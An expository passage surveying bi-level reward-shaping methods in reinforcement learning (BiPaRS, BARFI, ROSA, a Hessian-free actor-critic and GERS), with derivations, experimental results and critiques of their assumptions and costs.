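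Meta-gradient learning differentiates through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does. For a batch of N samples and a policy with n parameters, computation grows as N(n + m). Unlike LIRPG, BiPaRS then collects new experience with the updated policy to measure its task return. This requires more data, but the outer learner does not have to correct old data for the change in policy.

The incremental version also accounts for how the policy before each update depended on earlier weights, by carrying the derivative forward from one update to the next. This requires second derivatives, and the computation grows as Nn³. Hu and colleagues had to shrink the policy network and leave out the second-derivative term for Humanoid, the largest of their simulated bodies.

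### Helpful, harmful and random rewards

The main tests used the pole-balancing task CartPole, with up to 200 steps per episode and a task reward of −1 if the pole falls. The shaping reward F was 0.1 for pushing in the direction that rights the pole. Hu and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. When the agent chose between two pushes, PPO levelled off at about 170 steps without shaping and came close to 200 with weighted shaping. Adding F directly also worked well, as expected for a helpful reward. When the agent chose the exact force, the average weight on F rose from 1 to 1.5 with meta-gradient learning and to 1.8 with the incremental version.

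They then penalised the agent by 0.1 whenever it reduced the pole's angle. Agents that received this reward directly did badly throughout, and so did agents that used Harutyunyan and colleagues' conversion of advice into a potential. BiPaRS made the weights negative. With continuous forces, the two meta-gradient versions reached about 180 steps and explicit mapping reached 130. With two pushes, the meta-gradient versions did better than PPO had done without shaping. New agents trained with the finished weights from the start learned much faster and ended up better than unshaped PPO.

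The harmful reward was unusually easy to repair because it contained the same information as the helpful one, with the sign reversed. With random shaping rewards between −1 and 1, which contain no such information, all three versions of BiPaRS reached about 150 steps in the two-push task. This was better than the other shaping methods but worse than the 170 steps PPO reached without any shaping reward, so BiPaRS only partly prevented the random rewards from hurting performance.

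Hu and colleagues also set the learning rate for the weights 50 times higher in the harmful and random tests than in the helpful one, so that the weights would move quickly away from their initial value of 1. A designer who doesn't know whether a reward is harmful would not know which rate to choose, so the tests overstate how well the method can detect harmful rewards on its own.

In the tests where F was purely helpful or purely harmful, the agent learned better and faster with a single weight for all states than with any version of BiPaRS. BiPaRS did best only when F was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for a pole leaning left. Separate weights are therefore worth learning if the quality of F varies between states, but otherwise they just give the outer learner more to estimate.

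Hu and colleagues also trained five simulated bodies to move, with a shaping reward for using little torque, which conflicts with the task because running takes force. In Hopper, a one-legged body, the meta-gradient versions did far better than the baselines. The agents' torque fell at first, then rose again as they learned that weak movements earned little task reward. However, the baselines all used the torque reward in some form, so this test shows that the meta-gradient versions protect against a bad shaping reward, but not that they improve on training with the task reward alone.

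### Differentiating at the end of learning

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, give the outer learner more freedom. Their method, BARFI, trains the agent on

R_η = b + uR + vF

where b, u and v are learned functions. BARFI can ignore F by setting v to 0, but it can also shrink the task reward or replace it with b. BiPaRS always keeps the task reward at full strength, so an inner learner with useless weights still has a reason to pursue the task. BARFI's inner learner has no such safeguard.

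BARFI also computes the outer gradient differently. Suppose the inner learner has converged to policy parameters θ, where its average update Δ(θ, η) is zero. If η changes slightly, θ has to move so that the update is zero again:

∂Δ/∂η + (∂Δ/∂θ)(dθ/dη) = 0

Solving for the last factor gives

dθ/dη = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂η

Multiplying this by the policy gradient of the task return gives the outer gradient. This technique is called implicit differentiation. It depends only on the inner learner's final parameters, so the program doesn't have to store the intermediate ones. It also avoids LIRPG's short horizon, because it evaluates a reward by its effect on the final policy instead of on the next update.

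Take the single-decision task again, where the policy earns 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and η is a bonus for the better action. Without a limit, x would grow for ever, so the inner objective includes a penalty of 0.05x². The learner then stops where

p(1 − p)(1 + η) = 0.1x

With no bonus, this gives x = 1.50 and p = 0.817. At that point, ∂Δ/∂η is 0.150 and ∂Δ/∂x is −0.195, so each unit of bonus raises x by 0.150/0.195 = 0.77 and the task return by 0.150 × 0.77 = 0.115. A bonus of 0.1 should therefore raise p by about 0.0115. Solving the equation again with η = 0.1 gives p = 0.828, an increase of 0.011.

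In a neural network, ∂Δ/∂θ is a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, far too large to invert. BARFI approximates the inverse with the first few terms of a Neumann series, the matrix version of 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x). The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

The experiments used a cruder method than the derivation suggests. Between changes to the reward, the inner learner started from the previous policy and made 15 updates, which may not be enough to converge. Gupta and colleagues point out that the resulting error is bounded if the learner gets close enough to the solution. The series was also short, with five steps and a scaling factor of 0.0005 or 0.001. With these settings, it approximates the inverse well only in directions where the inner objective's curvature is roughly 1,000 or more. In much flatter directions, it roughly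 multiplies by a constant.

BARFI can also learn the inner learner's discount factor, with a penalty on high values. An agent with a low discount factor mostly ignores distant rewards, so it can do well at the task only if R_η gives it prompt and accurate feedback. The penalty therefore favours rewards that are easy to learn from over others that lead to equally good policies, a preference the literal bi-level problem lacks. This is the same idea as Laud and DeJong's reward horizon.

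In the extreme case, the discount factor is 0 and each action's reward equals its long-run task value, rescaled by how often the agent reaches that state and action. Gupta and colleagues prove that such a reward can correct known biases in the inner algorithm, such as those that arise when it learns from another policy's data without adjusting for the difference. The proof shows only that a suitable reward exists, and that reward depends on the current policy's values, which the agent is still trying to learn.

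### Good and bad hints in BARFI's tests

In CartPole, one shaping reward was 5 for agreeing with a good hand-made controller and −1 for disagreeing, and the other swapped these two values. In Mountain Car, the task reward was 1 for reaching the top. One shaping reward encouraged pushing in the direction the car was already moving, which is known to work, and the other encouraged high speed, which is only partly right. The table gives the average task return.

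| Task and shaping reward | BARFI | F added directly | F as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good controller | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| CartPole, reversed | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500 |
| Mountain Car, push with the motion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Mountain Car, high speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases. It lost little performance when the shaping reward was good and prevented failure when it was bad.

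A grid test reproduced the familiar looping problem. The agent received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 50 each time it entered the central cell. With γ = 0.99, entering that cell on every second step forever gives a discounted return of about 2,500. Agents that received the bonus directly learned to circle the centre, while BARFI learned a negative weight there. In another grid, F guided the agent correctly near the goal but drew it backwards when it was near the start, and BARFI learned to reverse F only near the start.

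The largest test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, with the usual penalty for torque as the shaping reward. All methods learned at the normal penalty, but when Gupta and colleagues quadrupled it, only BARFI and a variant that differentiates through every inner update made progress. The variant's memory use grows with the number of inner updates. BARFI adjusted only a constant and a single weight on the penalty in this test, so the result is little evidence about whether it can learn a complex reward for a complex body. The paper's experiments took the equivalent of about 15 years of computing on a single processor thread in total.

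### Why the potentials failed

The zeros and nines in the last column are weaker evidence against potential-based shaping than they appear, because the CartPole results fall outside Ng and colleagues' theorem. The potential in those experiments was F itself, which depends on the action. Using F directly as a potential discourages the recommended action, as it would with the expert advice that Harutyunyan and colleagues set out to convert. This reverses the effects of good and bad advice, as the table shows. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover potentials that depend on actions.

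The speed of the car in Mountain Car is a property of the state, so the failure lies in learning, not in the optimum. The same paper helps explain it by showing that potential-based shaping does not change the average update of a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The shaping rewards after step t telescope to −Φ(sₜ), which is the same for every action and so cancels out on average. The agent therefore gets the same average signal as from the task reward alone, which in this task comes only at the top of the hill. For Q-learning, a potential at least provides different starting values.

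Shaping does change how noisy the updates are. Suppose an episode lasts one step and every action earns 1. With Φ = 1, the potential cancels the reward and removes all the noise. With Φ = 3, the shaped reward is −2, and the variance of the update is four times what it would be without shaping. Ng and colleagues recommended potentials close to V*, but early in training an agent's policy usually earns far less than V*, so this can make the first updates noisier.

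### A second agent that places the rewards

BiPaRS and BARFI need a designer's hint to work with. Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, replace the designer with a second learning agent. Their method, ROSA, trains a Controller to do the task and a Shaper to decide in which states the Controller should receive shaping rewards, and how large they should be. While the shaping is on, the Controller receives

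Fₜ = cₜ − cₜ₋₁/γ

where cₜ is a number the Shaper chooses at step t. This is the form that Forbes and colleagues use when they take back each bonus one step later. The Shaper's numbers cancel along every path, provided that c is zero whenever the shaping switches on or off. The Controller's optimal policies therefore stay the same whatever the Shaper does.

The Shaper receives the Controller's reward, minus a penalty each time it turns the shaping on, plus a bonus when the Controller reaches an unfamiliar state. The penalty encourages the Shaper to concentrate on the states where shaping matters. Only the Shaper receives the novelty bonus, so the bonus cannot make the Controller seek novelty instead of doing the task. ExploRS also combines learned rewards with novelty, but it gives its count bonus to the agent doing the task and relies on the bonus fading.

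Mguni and colleagues also prove that the two agents converge to a stable solution, and that after some finite number of updates the Controller does at least as well as it would without the Shaper. That could take more updates than any practical training run includes. A theorem about the final solution also cannot show that the Shaper speeds up learning, because the optimal policy is the same whatever rewards the Shaper chooses.

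In experiments with ROSA, the Controller learned to choose better goals with the Shaper's help. In a maze with an easy goal worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1, it first went mostly to the easy goal, then switched to the harder one as the Shaper added rewards along the route. In a maze with a large empty region, RND kept rewarding the agent for exploring that region, while the Shaper learned to ignore it. ROSA clearly beat the other methods on CartPole with sparse rewards and on *Gravitar*, and matched the best of them on *Solaris* and *Super Mario*. BiPaRS was compared only on CartPole because it needs a hand-made shaping reward, which the other games lacked. In a grid test, ROSA still outperformed PPO when Mguni and colleagues removed the novelty bonus, but it worked well there only with a switching cost between about 0.01 and 0.1. Designers using ROSA don't have to supply a shaping reward,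 but they do have to tune this cost for each task.

### What the convergence theorems cover

BARFI's derivation assumes that the inner learner converges, and BiPaRS's theorem gives a gradient without proving that following it converges. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* provides a convergence proof for a general problem in which an outer learner sets the reward for an inner one. Its algorithm also avoids the second derivatives that make implicit differentiation computationally demanding.

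The algorithm trains two inner policies at once. The first maximises the current reward, while the second also gives some weight to the outer objective. The difference between the states they visit and the actions they take indicates how the reward should change. If the second policy collects less of the shaping reward F than the first, the weight on F should fall. The algorithm updates the reward parameters more slowly than the policies, so the policies can track the changing reward without converging after every update.

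The proof also has to handle ties between optimal inner policies. In the two-state example, finishing and looping tie when the bonus is about 0.211. The inner learner could return either policy or any mixture, so the task return could be anything from 0 to 0.9. The algorithm breaks such ties by adding a bonus for randomness to the inner objective and gradually removing it. The paper proves that the inner solution then approaches the most random of the optimal policies. In the example, that policy turns back at B 76% of the time and has a task return of 0.56. This rule makes the outer problem well defined, but it doesn't select the tied policy that is best for the task.

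A fading randomness bonus allows the method to solve the original problem, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. The bound on the squared outer gradient shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/10) after k steps, so halving it takes 1,024 times as many steps. A constant bonus improves the rate to k^(−1/3), so that halving the bound takes only 8 times as many steps, but it changes the problem being solved. In a test on a 10 by 10 grid, where the outer learner chose the position of a goal, both constant settings led to worse solutions than the fading one.

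The assumptions are also strict. The task must have finitely many states and actions, an episode must be able to start in any state, and every policy must keep returning to every state. The last condition rules out tasks with irreversible mistakes and even the two-state example, where the run ends at the goal. The proof also requires a matrix of second derivatives to be invertible for every policy, though the algorithm never computes it. The paper's experiments covered placing goals and training a small language model to write cheerful tweets, but not judging a designer's shaping reward.

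Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a stationary point, which can be as bad as looping forever with a bonus of 0.5 in the two-state example. To avoid such flat regions, Gupta and colleagues recommend adding to the inner objective either a penalty on large policy parameters or a bonus for randomness.

Even the best possible weights would not provide policy invariance either. Like Sorg's rewards for bounded agents, they suit only the inner learner they were tuned on. A weight of 0.5 might help a learner that always stops training before it discovers the loop, but one that trained for longer might find the loop. PIES avoids this risk by fading its advice to zero, whereas BiPaRS and BARFI normally keep their learned reward.

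### Searching without gradients

An outer learner that cannot differentiate through the inner one can still try different rewards and compare the results. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that must work in unfamiliar conditions. Their method, GERS, trains agents in a single simulated environment and tests them in 25 others, where properties such as friction or mass are between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. It receives only a score from these 25. A developer might face this restriction when a client will report how well an agent performed on a private computer network but not what it did there.

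The shaping reward is a weighted sum of the agent's sensor readings and actions. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, generates 60 sets of weights at a time. PPO trains an agent with each set, and CMA-ES uses the agents' scores to choose the next sets. All 60 agents start from the previous round's best-scoring policy rather than from scratch.

The optimal policy in the training environment may depend on that environment's exact friction and mass, so GERS needs a shaping reward that can change which policy is optimal. The table shows the average return in 100 new environments over five trials. Domain randomisation, the usual remedy, trains directly on the original environment and the 25 others, which requires full access that GERS does not need.

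| Task | PPO, one environment | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS outperformed ordinary PPO in every task and roughly matched domain randomisation overall. It remained robust when one physical property fell outside the range covered by the 25 environments, but its performance dropped sharply when two did.

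The search requires a lot of computation. After 30 million steps of initial training, it runs up to 100 rounds in which each of 60 agents trains for 81,920 steps. This adds up to about 490 million steps, whereas domain randomisation uses 50 million in total. Computing the test scores takes up to 600,000 further episodes. The 60 agents can train in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

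It is also unclear how much the shaping contributed. GERS keeps the best of 60 policies in each round, which could improve the results even if every agent trained on the unmodified task reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose running the same search with a fixed reward to separate the two effects.
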